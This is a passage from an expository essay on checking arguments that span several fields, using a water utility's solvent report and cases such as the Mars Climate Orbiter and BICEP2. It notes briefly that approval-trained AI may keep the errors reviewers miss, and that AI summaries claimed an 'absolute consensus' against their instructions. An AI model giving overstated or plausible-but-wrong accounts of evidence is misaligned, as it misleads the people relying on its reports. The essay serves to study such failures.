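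A machine can check whether one component's guarantee meets another's assumption, just as it can check Lean proofs, and Rushby used a theorem prover to verify that a rule for circular cases is sound. In the specialists' forms, deciding whether "average concentration in groundwater" meets "average concentration at the tap" takes some knowledge of both fields. The utility can use the forms to find where it needs such a judgment, but someone still has to make it.

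### When experts can only rule things out

All this assumes that a specialist can say whether a claim in her field is true. Yin and colleagues start from a harder case, in which an expert, such as their cardiologist, can say at most that the answer lies outside her field.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with K possible answers, each belonging to a different field, and one expert per field. For each question, the researchers choose an expert at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, they know the right answer, and if she says no, they know only that the answer in her field is wrong. For the questions where the expert said no, they then calculate q, the proportion on which the AI system avoided the answer she ruled out.

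The system's accuracy A is lower than q, because a system can avoid the excluded answer and still be wrong. A right answer never matches the excluded one. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of expert makes each wrong answer equally likely to be the excluded one. The proportion of matches, 1 − q, is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1), and rearranging gives the estimator:

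A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible answers and the system avoids the excluded one 90 percent of the time. Then A = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, so the system is right on about 70 percent of the questions.

An exclusion carries less information than a right answer. Matching the precision of n right answers takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. In the example, matching 100 right answers takes about 386 exclusions. The number rises steeply with more options and lower accuracy. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, it takes 71 exclusions to replace one right answer.

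Yin and colleagues tried the method on several standard tests for AI. On medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67 percent over three runs, against 92.66 percent from the full answer key. On a broader test, the average estimate was 77 percent against 78, but the standard deviation across runs was more than 12 points, compared with less than 2 when using the same number of right answers. The estimates were even less stable on a small set of Japanese financial reports, which the system had to sort into 16 industries. Combining a few right answers with many exclusions usually gave steadier results than using either alone. The researchers also used their estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organize AI systems, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

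No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers already knew the right answers and generated the exclusions from them, so the experiments confirm that the arithmetic works but not that real cardiologists would exclude answers reliably. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap. They also say the method may not suit open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions.

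The solvent report is a problem of that kind. An average over many questions would also be the same whether or not this report treats the filter correctly. The experts judge only whether the final answer belongs to their field, not the steps that led to it, and a hybridized question, in Ballantyne's sense, may have an answer that belongs to no single field.

Yin and colleagues suggest that debugging software could fit their format, because engineers who look after different parts of a product can each confirm that the bug is not in theirs. This would often narrow the search. But the programmers behind Rushby's two programs could both truthfully say that their program does exactly what it should, and the two programs would still never start when run together.

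### From the checked parts to the unchecked ones

Suppose the specialists approve 40 of an argument's 50 steps outright, and nobody can judge the other ten. If errors are as likely in the unchecked steps as in the checked ones, we can infer that the other ten are probably fine too, just as people judge a crate of apples by tasting a few.

Even then, 40 approvals do not rule out a substantial risk of error in the remaining steps. If one step in 14 were wrong, with the errors scattered at random, 40 steps in a row would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. Ten more steps would then contain at least one error slightly more often than not.

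If a specialist finds a long run of correct steps, that is some evidence that the steps nobody checked are also correct, since a careless author is often careless throughout. But the unchecked steps are not a random sample. Many of them connect one discipline to another, and the author may have found them difficult for the same reason that no specialist could judge them. Error rates can differ considerably between types of statement within one report.

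The inference also fails if the author has already corrected the draft in response to reviewers. Suppose a draft has ten errors within its fragments and ten at its seams. Specialists find nine of the errors in the fragments and the author corrects them, but nobody examines the seams. The revised version has one error left in its fragments and still has ten at its seams. A new group of specialists would find the fragments almost perfect, and they would be badly wrong to assume the same of the seams.

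An AI system trained on human approval may have gone through a similar process many times. This training rewards whatever reviewers accept, so it tends to remove the errors they catch and leave the ones they miss, even if the system has no intention to deceive. The argument does not establish how large the effect is in any actual system, but it means that the quality of the checked parts is poor evidence about the rest, particularly when the text is persuasive.

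It is better to choose a few of the unchecked steps at random and have them examined thoroughly, even if that means paying specialists from two fields to work together. If three of ten steps that connect fields are checked this way and all three are sound, that is stronger evidence about the other seven than any number of sound parts within single fields.

People are also poor judges of the parts they cannot check. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* (1950) used ancient texts from many cultures to argue that the Earth had nearly collided with other bodies in the solar system. Biblical Archaeology Review's *Inside BAR* (1980) summarizes the best-known part of the theory, in which a comet passed close to the Earth, caused several biblical events and later became the planet Venus. Few people knew enough about both astronomy and ancient languages and literature to judge the book.

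In *Broca's Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan recalls discussing Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* with a distinguished professor of Semitics, who thought the Assyriology, Egyptology and biblical scholarship were nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. Sagan rejected the astronomy but found the collection of legends "stunning", though he admitted that he was no expert on the cultures they came from and that some experts had been less impressed.

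If someone had asked each man only about his own field, both would have rejected the book, and the utility's forms would have worked well. The problem was that each was impressed by the half outside his field, even though the faults he found in his own half gave him reason to suspect the rest. Sagan reconstructed this one conversation from memory, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it is a good reason not to count a specialist's praise for work in other people's fields.

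Sagan and the professor at least knew where their own fields ended. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, discusses experts who do not notice that they have left theirs. Mars proposes that an expert will do worse than a novice on a problem that resembles the ones she knows but has different causes. The familiar features trigger her usual reasoning, and she does not doubt it because it has served her well. A novice would find the problem strange and proceed cautiously. Mars expects the effect to be strongest when two fields use the same words for different processes, when the expert is under pressure to answer at once, and when she learns only much later whether she was right.

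All three could apply to the toxicologist. "Exposure" and "risk" may mean something different in the economist's chapter, the utility wants her form by Friday, and any cancers will appear decades from now. But Mars offers the idea as a theory, reports no new experiments and says a way of testing it is still to come. Ballantyne's example of the historians also suggests a more modest version of the theory, since historians who specialized in other subjects still did better than students. Mars accepts that experts outperform novices when a new problem has the same structure as the old ones. The prediction covers only problems that resemble the old ones superficially, and an expert may be unable to tell the two kinds apart.

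Mars also argues that careful thought will not correct the error, because the expert will still be using the same unsuitable concepts. If so, the utility would gain little by asking the toxicologist to reconsider her assumptions. It would do better to have the economist read her form and say what he takes each word to mean.

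## Errors that arise when one field uses another's result

An error at a seam is easy to miss because the specialists on both sides may have done their own work correctly. The gardener's weight for dry soil and the engineer's limit for the garage roof were both correct. Whoever checks the seams of the solvent report therefore needs questions that specialists would not think to ask about their own parts. The table gives one such question for each of five kinds of error, though the list is not complete and some errors fit more than one row.

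| Error | What happens | Question that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatched units or time base | One field states a number per pound or per season, and the next reads it per newton or per year. | In what units, and over what period, does each side state this number? |
| Changed meaning | Both fields use one word for two things. | What would each of you measure to check this claim? |
| Lost caveat | A result moves to another field and its warning stays behind. | What did the people who produced this say it could not show? |
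| False independence, including double counting | Two results share a source, and the argument treats them as separate. | What single mistake would make both of them wrong? |
| Misplaced claim | A claim sits in a chapter whose reviewers cannot judge it. | Who has reviewed this sentence, and was it their subject? |

### Units and periods

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters, which slightly changed its path. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a data file about the firings to work out where it was heading. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software that produced the file gave the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of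 force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor.

Navigators had planned for the Mars Climate Orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on its first approach. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres in the last week, and to as little as 110 in the last hour. The orbiter could survive a pass as low as about 80 kilometres. NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, and a later reconstruction put its lowest point at 57 kilometres.

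A written specification correctly required newton-seconds, and the navigators trusted it, but the software did not follow it. A claim map should include this sort of record wherever one field uses another's result, but the record is of little use unless somebody checks the actual numbers against it.

Such a comparison was possible because the orbiter's own computer calculated the same changes of velocity in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake. The navigators had noticed something odd in April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files, but they could measure the orbiter's speed only along the line of sight from Earth, and the firings pushed it mostly sideways. They also tried to resolve the problem by email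 instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

The engineers had cancelled a daily half-turn of the spacecraft that would have reduced the need for firings, and nobody told the navigators. The firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, which increased the effect of the wrong unit. Four days after the loss, the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later. SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reproduces the press release on the loss, which quotes a statement attributing the loss more to the failure to detect the error than to the error itself.

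Readers can also confuse periods of time. A reader who took the solvent report's lifetime risk for an annual one would overestimate the annual risk about seventyfold. A computer can catch some mistakes of this kind, such as a value in pounds where the calculation requires newtons. But it won't catch the year's highest reading used in place of the average, because both are in micrograms per litre.

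### Words with two meanings

Some mismatches are in what a term refers to rather than in its units. Meteorologists use "Spanish plume" in connection with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review of 102 articles found that some used the term for a stream of dry air high above the ground, some for the wider weather pattern, and some for both. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools record which meaning each of the same articles used. The tools agreed with the human reviewers on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the articles.

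The tools were much better at copying sentences than at judging what the terms in them meant. Two of the three quoted the articles word for word every time, and the third did so in 94 of 101 cases. A reader who checked only the quotations would therefore have found almost nothing wrong, even though a tool could misjudge the main term of a sentence it had quoted exactly.

The tools then wrote summaries of the whole literature, and two experts found errors that checking the citations would not catch. One summary shortened "capping inversion", a layer of air that stops storms from forming, to CIN, which meteorologists use for something else, "convective inhibition". Another called the plume warm and moist, but the scientists who first described it in 1968 meant warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so the tool could have cited a real source for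 its error.

All of this happened within meteorology, where readers can at least learn both meanings. A toxicologist and an economist who use the word "risk" differently may never find out. Asking them to define it may not help, because each will give a definition that sounds sensible to the other. Asking what they would measure is more useful. To check for a Spanish plume, one meteorologist would measure the humidity a few kilometres up while another would look at a weather map, so the difference would be obvious.

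### Caveats that stay behind

In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced it had found a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe. Gravitational waves from the universe's first moments could have left such a pattern, but so could dust in our own galaxy, which is the subject of a different specialty. *BICEP2 I* (2014) says the team chose its patch of sky because maps showed exceptionally little dust there. It adds that earlier studies had predicted that dust and similar sources would contribute far less than the telescope detected, "although they note considerable uncertainties".

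Those maps showed how bright the dust was but not how strongly its light was polarized, and the argument for gravitational waves depended on the polarization. *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) points out that this part of the sky has little dust but appears to be more polarized than average, so faint dust emission does not guarantee that its polarized part is negligible.

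The Planck satellite had better data on polarized dust, but its team's papers that year left out 21 percent of the sky, including the BICEP2 region, because they covered only areas where the uncertainties were small and dust dominated the signal. Without published data, people digitized slides from talks. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) says that the best evidence both for and against dust came from slides "that were not intended to be used this way". People who take numbers from a slide can easily miss the caveats, because the speaker's reservations are usually in the talk or in a paper that has yet to appear. Some researchers belonged to both teams, so having people who knew both sides was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

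The measurement was sound. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) reports that a related instrument, the Keck Array, detected the same signal at more than five standard deviations, which chance alone would very rarely produce. A reviewer asked only about the telescope would have been right to approve the measurement. But determining the signal's cause required data from both teams, which Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015) combined in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*.

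When one field uses another's result, it isn't practical to pass on every caveat. A scientific result may have dozens, and a reader who receives them all will probably ignore them all. Only the caveats that would change the next calculation need to be passed on. The specialist who supplies the result often can't identify these, because she doesn't know what the next calculation is. The best remedy may be to tell her exactly how someone will use her number and ask what worries her about that use.

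### Evidence counted twice

Suppose a water utility has two pumps, each of which fails in one storm in 100. An engineer multiplies the two figures and expects both pumps to fail in one storm in 10,000. But both draw power from the same line, which goes down in one storm in 200, so both pumps fail at least 50 times as often as the engineer expected. The figures for the individual pumps are correct, since they include power cuts, but multiplying them is valid only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely.

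*Double counting* means treating several papers as independent evidence when they rely on the same data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a literature review should avoid doing this with papers that analyse the same dataset or the same group of patients. Double counting is harder to avoid when an argument spans several fields. A single clinical trial may appear in a medical journal as evidence that a drug works and in an economics journal as evidence that it saves money. A specialist in either field would see the trial only once and have no reason to object. Only somebody who checked the sources for both parts of the argument would notice that a flaw in the trial would weaken both papers.

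Repeated runs of an AI system can also look like more independent evidence than they are. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, wanted to validate one of its findings about why certain neurons are vulnerable to ageing. They told a data-analysis agent the claim and had it run five tests each on the original mouse data, a second set of mouse data, and data from people with Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen of the 15 runs supported the finding. But five runs on the same data would all be affected by any flaw in it, and all 15 used the same agent, which had been told what result to expect. A reader should probably count the runs as three pieces of evidence at most, and treat even those as related.

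In the solvent report, a hydrogeologist might support the concentration measured in the wells with a computer model that gives the same figure. This agreement would be reassuring unless she had adjusted the model until it matched the wells. If the utility asks her whether the two estimates are independent, she may well say yes, because she used two methods. If it instead asks what single mistake would make both wrong, she is more likely to think of contaminated samples.

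### Claims outside their reviewers' subject

Of the 102 articles that mention Spanish plumes, only 18 discuss them at any length. When a journal receives an article about hail damage, for example, it looks for reviewers who know about hail. They probably read a passing remark about the plume less critically than the main findings, but the remark still appears in a peer-reviewed article.

Al Kalbani and colleagues found that AI tools had trouble distinguishing passing mentions of the plume from real discussion. All three tools recognized all 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled between 40 and 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial. In the longest of the three summaries, 61 of the 79 articles cited mention the plume only in passing. Even if all those citations are accurate, they could lead a reader to overestimate the strength of the evidence.

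A claim can also be misplaced within a single report. If the economics chapter says in half a sentence that the treatment plant will remove the solvent, the economist will have no particular reason to doubt it, and an engineer who could judge it may never read that chapter. A claim map should therefore label each claim by who can judge it. The Mars board found a comparable problem at NASA, where staff had not been adequately trained to recognize that the thruster software was critical to the mission.

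### The two faults in the solvent report

The solvent report contains two errors of the kinds described above. The first, which the specialists' forms revealed, is a mix-up of two time bases. The toxicologist needs a long-term average, but the figure of 50 micrograms per litre is a wet-season peak. The average over the year is 20 micrograms per litre.

The second error concerns the toxicologist's 0.1, a cautious upper estimate three times her central one. The economist took it as a prediction of how many people would fall ill. This could be called a lost caveat or a word that changed its meaning.

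The benefit is a product of the figures from all four fields, so each correction simply scales it down:

| Corrections made | Cancer cases | Benefit | Benefit minus the $90 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | $286 million | $196 million |
| Annual average concentration | 11.4 | $114 million | $24 million |
| Central estimate of the cancer risk | 9.5 | $95 million | $5 million |
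| Both | 3.8 | $38 million | −$52 million |

The two faults together reverse the recommendation, though neither does so alone. The plant is worth its cost as long as the benefit stays above 31.5 percent of the original figure. Using the average concentration reduces the benefit to 40 percent of that figure, using the central estimate reduces it to 33.3 percent, and using both reduces it to 13.3 percent.

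A common way of testing such reports, changing one figure at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds, does not catch this problem. A conscientious panel would also miss it. If the hydrogeologist learned that her figure was a peak, she could redo the sum, find that the plant still paid for itself, and reasonably decide that the matter wasn't worth a meeting. The toxicologist could separately do the same.

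It is safer to make all the corrections at once. If they all lower the benefit, this gives the lowest value it can take, and if that still exceeds the cost, no further tests are needed. If some corrections raise the benefit and others lower it, it is better to try the combinations. A computer can quickly test all 1,024 combinations of ten possible corrections, but it can include only corrections that somebody has thought of.

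Each specialist's choice was sound by the standards of her own field. A peak reading is right for deciding whether the water ever breaks a legal limit, and an upper estimate is right for deciding how much solvent to allow. Each chose a cautious figure, perhaps because she assumed that nobody else would. But the peak is 2.5 times the average and the upper estimate is 3 times the central one, so together they inflate the benefit by a factor of 7.5.

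The directors might reasonably answer that they would rather be too careful than too careless with drinking water, but the report doesn't show them how much that caution costs. With both corrections, the plant would be worth building only if preventing a case of cancer were worth about $23.6 million, whereas the economist valued it at $10 million. The directors can decide to pay that much, provided they know they are doing so.

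The central estimate may also be the wrong figure for the economist to use, because the expected number of cases depends on the mean of the possible risks. A small chance that the solvent is much more dangerous than it seems could put the mean well above the central estimate. At the average concentration, the plant would pay for itself if the mean were at least 79 percent of the upper estimate. The toxicologist could say whether a mean that high is plausible, but only if somebody explained to her why it mattered.

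### How often AI systems get the connections wrong

The accuracy study of Kosmos, published in November 2025, comes fairly close to a count of such errors. The developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them into results of data analysis, claims from the literature, and syntheses that interpret the two. Scientists with expertise in the subject then judged each statement "supported" or "refuted" without seeing the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited for it. They found 79.4 percent of the statements accurate.

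| Type of statement | What the expert had to do | Accurate | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | Try to reproduce the result from the data | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | Look for support in published work | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | Judge whether the statement follows from its context | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Mitchener and colleagues give percentages but not counts. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit all the percentages and add up to 102. There is little evidence about synthesis. With 11 correct statements out of 19, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 36 to 77 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The gap between synthesis and the rest is probably real, since chance would produce one this large only about 2 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and they come from just three reports.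 One unusually bad line of reasoning in a single report could account for several of the errors.

Experts judging a synthesis received a summary of the relevant context and were told to assume it was correct. They therefore tested whether the conclusion followed from the context, not whether the context was true. In one case, the summary said that chilled mice had a slightly higher proportion of certain fats in their brains than mice kept warm, 0.310 against 0.300. Kosmos concluded that this shift was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the brain. The expert rejected the conclusion, partly because the untreated mice fell in between and partly because such a small change might have no effect.

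A synthesis of this kind is only a rough proxy for a case where one field uses another's result. It usually combines an analysis with literature from the same discipline, so one expert could judge the whole step. When a step crosses disciplines, there may be no such expert, and nobody knows whether Kosmos does better or worse there. The three percentages also measure somewhat different things, because an expert can reproduce a correlation exactly but has to judge whether an inference is reasonable. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which may have changed some verdicts.

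The developers ran the study themselves, although the abstract describes the judges as independent. They openly report the weak result for synthesis and suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant findings with scientifically valuable ones. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* states that "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate". That figure covers all 102 statements, 83 of which report an analysis or a published finding. Most people would call only the other 19 conclusions, and 57.9 percent of those were accurate. The sentence in the announcement omits the paper's caveat about synthesis.

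Kosmos is about a year old, and later studies have tested newer systems in other ways. In the Spanish plume study, two experts scored summaries by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's NotebookLM from 1 to 5, and both rated all three tools higher for accuracy than for insight. All three tools also overstated how far the literature agreed. Their instructions forbade them to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it, yet one tool's summary described an "absolute consensus". The experts disagreed about which tool was best, and one of the experts had led the earlier review of the same articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions penalized unsupported claims without rewarding good interpretation, so the summaries may have been too cautious.

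Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in medicine, described in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They gave AI systems more than 9,000 questions that experts had already answered in systematic reviews, and blocked the systems from looking up those answers. They scored each system on what share of its facts were right and what share of the experts' facts it included. The best of eight systems scored 0.337 out of 1, about what it would get if a third of its facts were right and it included a third of the experts' facts. Princeton University's *SciConBench*, a web page that tracks newer models on the same test, reports that a high proportion of their conclusions contradict the expert review on at least one fact. Omitting facts also lowers the score, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were errors in combining evidence.

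*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) examined 126 runs in which AI systems worked in simulated versions of real laboratories. Another AI model compared each report with the hidden truth, and the researchers checked 29 borderline verdicts and changed one. The model classified 43 reports as correct, 69 as "plausible but wrong" and 6 as incomplete, and the other 8 runs produced no report. A "plausible but wrong" report got a main point wrong or left it unresolved when the evidence could have settled it. The researchers deliberately chose more failed runs than successful ones, so these numbers do not give an error rate. They do suggest that readers can't count on a faulty report to look faulty, since 69 of the 75 faulty reports were classified as plausible.

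### What goes wrong when AI agents pass work on

Unlike these studies, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by the kind of connection that failed. They studied teams of AI agents in which each agent does part of a task and passes its result to the next. Annotators read 824 logs from these teams and classified what went wrong in the handoffs.

| Error | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
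| Corrupted signal | 36.8% | An agent passes on a wrong fact or unit, and the next one uses it without question |
| Missing data | 29.1% | A condition or a unit gets left out |
| Drifting reference | 27.3% | Two agents use one name for different things |
| Wrong capability | 6.8% | An agent receives a job it cannot do |

These errors resemble errors between disciplines fairly closely. A missing condition corresponds to a lost caveat, a drifting reference to a word whose meaning has changed, and an agent with the wrong skills to an economist reading about water treatment. Missing data and drifting references make up more than half of the total, and in both cases the result itself may be correct, so a specialist who checked only each agent's result would miss many of these errors.

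The comparison has limits. The percentages are shares of the errors found at handoffs, so they don't measure how often handoffs fail. The agents were also working on test problems, and two copies of a language model may share nearly all their training, unlike a toxicologist and an economist. That shared training could make drifting references less common among agents than among people, and shared mistakes more common.

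The classification omits false independence because the annotators examined one message at a time, and no single message would show that two agents had relied on the same source. A utility that examined the three seams of the solvent report one by one would also miss it. The utility could build the plant after finding the wet-season peak at one seam and the upper estimate at another, and correctly judging that neither changes the recommendation.

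## Calculating how far the separate approvals support the conclusion

Suppose the water utility receives a second report that, like the first, has four fragments joined by three seams. Specialists have approved every fragment, but nobody has examined the seams. The directors want to know how likely it is that the whole argument holds. Nobody has measured the probabilities needed to calculate this, so this example assumes, only for illustration, that an approved fragment has a 95 percent chance of being right and an unchecked seam has an 85 percent chance.

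### Multiplying the chances

If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that everything holds is the product of the separate chances:

0.95⁴ × 0.85³ = 0.81 × 0.61 = 0.50

Each part looks fairly safe, yet the argument is as likely to fail as to hold.

If the utility asked the four specialists to recheck their work and this raised each fragment to 0.99, the total would rise to 0.59. Even perfect fragments would raise it only to 0.61. If the utility instead had the three seams checked until each reached 0.95, the total would be 0.70. Checking only two of the seams would give 0.62, which is still higher than the total from having all four specialists recheck their work.

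This comparison depends on the seams starting out weaker than the fragments. If the seams were already at 0.95, the money would be better spent on the four fragments, because there are more of them. But 0.85 may be too high for an unchecked seam in an AI-written report. Experts accepted only 57.9 percent of Kosmos's syntheses, which are a rough proxy for seams. Replacing 0.85 with 0.579 reduces the total to 0.16.

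### If the errors are not independent

Multiplying probabilities without checking that the events are independent can do great harm. At the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons, a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death to get the chance of two. Without the assumption of independence, the answer in the utility's case could lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85.

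Suppose that in 100 reports like this one, each of the four fragments is wrong in 5 and each of the three seams is wrong in 15. That makes 4 × 5 + 3 × 15 = 65 errors. At worst, every error falls in a different report, leaving 35 reports sound. At best, the errors at one seam fall in 15 reports and all the other errors fall in those same 15, leaving 85 sound.

If the parts have error probabilities e₁, e₂ and so on, the chance that all of them hold is at least 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + …), or zero if that is negative, and at most 1 minus the largest e.

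| Each fragment | Each seam | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The true figure is probably somewhat above the independent one, because errors tend to cluster in the work of careless authors, and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. But moderate clustering makes little difference. If half the reports came from careful authors whose seams hold 95 percent of the time, and half from careless ones whose seams hold 75 percent of the time, the figure would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52. It would come close to 0.85 only if the errors overlapped almost completely. It is harder to see why errors would occur together less often than chance, so a figure near 0.35 also seems unlikely, though the directors can't rule it out from the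 approvals alone.

### A failed argument can have a true conclusion

All these figures are probabilities that the argument is sound. An argument is sound if all its premises are true and its inferences are valid, which is the standard definition discussed in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (Korb, 2003). The conclusion can be true even if the argument is unsound. For example, the plant might be worth building because the solvent also causes a disease that the report never mentions, or because the error was too small to matter. In the first solvent report, neither of the two faults alone would have overturned the recommendation.

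The probability that the conclusion is true is therefore

P(true) = P(sound) + P(not sound) × P(true if not sound)

Suppose the directors think that a plant like this has a 30 percent chance of being worth its cost even if the report's argument is unsound. If the argument has a 0.50 chance of being sound, the recommendation has a 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65 chance of being right. The directors have to estimate the 30 percent from what they know about similar plants and what kinds of error they think likely, not from the report.

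The same reasoning limits how much an argument can lower a reader's estimate of a risk, even when it concludes that the risk is tiny. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, discusses arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the world. Such an argument might put the probability of disaster at 1 in 10²⁰. But a reader who is only 99 percent sure that the argument is sound can reduce her estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, because her earlier estimate still applies in the other 1 percent of cases. If the utility's directors read a report concluding that the solvent was almost certainly harmless, and its argument had a 0.50 chance of being sound, the report could at most halve their earlier estimate of the probability of harm.

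### Voting on the steps or on the conclusion

The utility may want several specialists for each fragment, and they may disagree. It could ask them all to vote on the conclusion, or it could ask them to vote on each step and work out the conclusion from the results. The two methods can give opposite answers, as List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In an example they take from legal scholarship, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and three judges disagree:

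| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court as a whole accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every member equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgments on that proposition. Such a procedure can't guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

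In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise has two votes out of three, so a vote on the premises would commit them to buying the device. A panel that votes step by step can similarly pass an argument that every member thinks is unsound.

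A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the requirements. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes a way to do this that suits specialists, the *distributed premise-based procedure*. The group splits into subgroups, each subgroup votes only on its own premise, and the group derives the conclusion from the majority verdicts. Members no longer have equal weight on every question, since a toxicologist has no say about groundwater, and nobody votes on the conclusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies substances in a broadly similar way.

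The group can no longer contradict itself, but its answer may depend on which expert judges which claim. List imagines three experts who must decide whether particles in a city's air exceed a certain level, and whether that level would significantly increase the risk of respiratory disease. Expert 1 accepts both claims, expert 2 accepts only the first, and expert 3 accepts only the second. If expert 1 judges the particle level and expert 2 judges the health effect, the group reports no significant increase in risk, but if expert 3 replaces expert 2, the group reports a significant increase.

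### When judging the premises works better

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion when there is a correct answer. Voting on the premises is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake along the way. If the same majority gets every premise right, each premise has a majority that gets it right, but this can also happen when the majorities differ from one premise to another, as in the court.

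Voting on the conclusion is sometimes more likely to give the correct answer than voting on each premise, if correct answers reached for wrong reasons also count. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper, uses the example of a university that gives tenure to people who are good at both teaching and research. A voter may mistake a good teacher for a poor one, overlook the candidate's weak research, and still correctly vote against tenure. Such lucky mistakes help only when the right answer is no. They matter most when there are few voters, the voters are not very competent, and most candidates do not meet both requirements.

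Suppose half of all candidates meet each of two standards, independently of the other, and each voter is right about each standard 60 percent of the time. By Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas, three voters reach the right decision 73 percent of the time if they vote on the conclusion and 71 percent if they vote on the premises. With 101 voters, the figures are 75 and 98 percent.

For someone checking whether an argument is sound, truth for the right reasons is the better test. Another, more basic reason for specialists not to vote on the conclusion is that the model assumes every voter can judge every premise. Suppose each member of a panel is right 90 percent of the time in her own field but only 60 percent in the other three. If all four premises are true, the chance that she accepts them all is 0.9 × 0.6³, or 0.19. A large panel of such people would almost certainly reject a true conclusion.

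According to List, if members are equally reliable on every premise and judge them independently, a large group that votes on the conclusion will recognize a true one only if each member's reliability exceeds 0.71 with two premises, or 0.79 with three. The same formula gives 0.84 with four. The group will seldom accept a false conclusion, which may appeal to directors who mainly fear wasting $90 million, but this is partly because it rejects nearly everything.

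The threshold depends on members judging the premises independently. List (2002) points out in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that if each member were right about one premise exactly when she was right about the other, the two procedures would always agree.

Splitting the group also has a drawback, because fewer people judge each premise. List calculates how much specializing has to improve people's judgment to make up for this. Suppose there are 52 people and four premises. If everyone judges every premise and is right 60 percent of the time, dividing them into four groups of 13, one per premise, makes the group more accurate once specializing raises each person's reliability above 69 percent. If they start at 75 percent, they need to reach 91 percent.

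Most toxicologists would be little better than chance on a technical question in hydrogeology, so the gain from specializing should usually be large enough. But a person who reads the whole report might notice that the figure in one chapter isn't the one the next chapter needs, even if she is a mediocre judge of both. Dividing the group takes away that chance, and List's calculation doesn't count the loss.

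The result can also depend on how the map-maker has divided the argument. Suppose three hydrogeologists consider two kinds of evidence for the solvent concentration, well samples and a computer model, either of which would be enough. One trusts only the samples, another only the model, and the third neither. If they vote on the samples and the model separately, both fail, so the panel rejects the concentration. But if they vote on the concentration itself, it passes by two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example with the same structure and leave open how serious the problem is. A utility can avoid picking the level of detail that gives the result it wants by deciding which boxes of the claim map the specialists will vote on before anyone votes.

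### More specialists and the same seams

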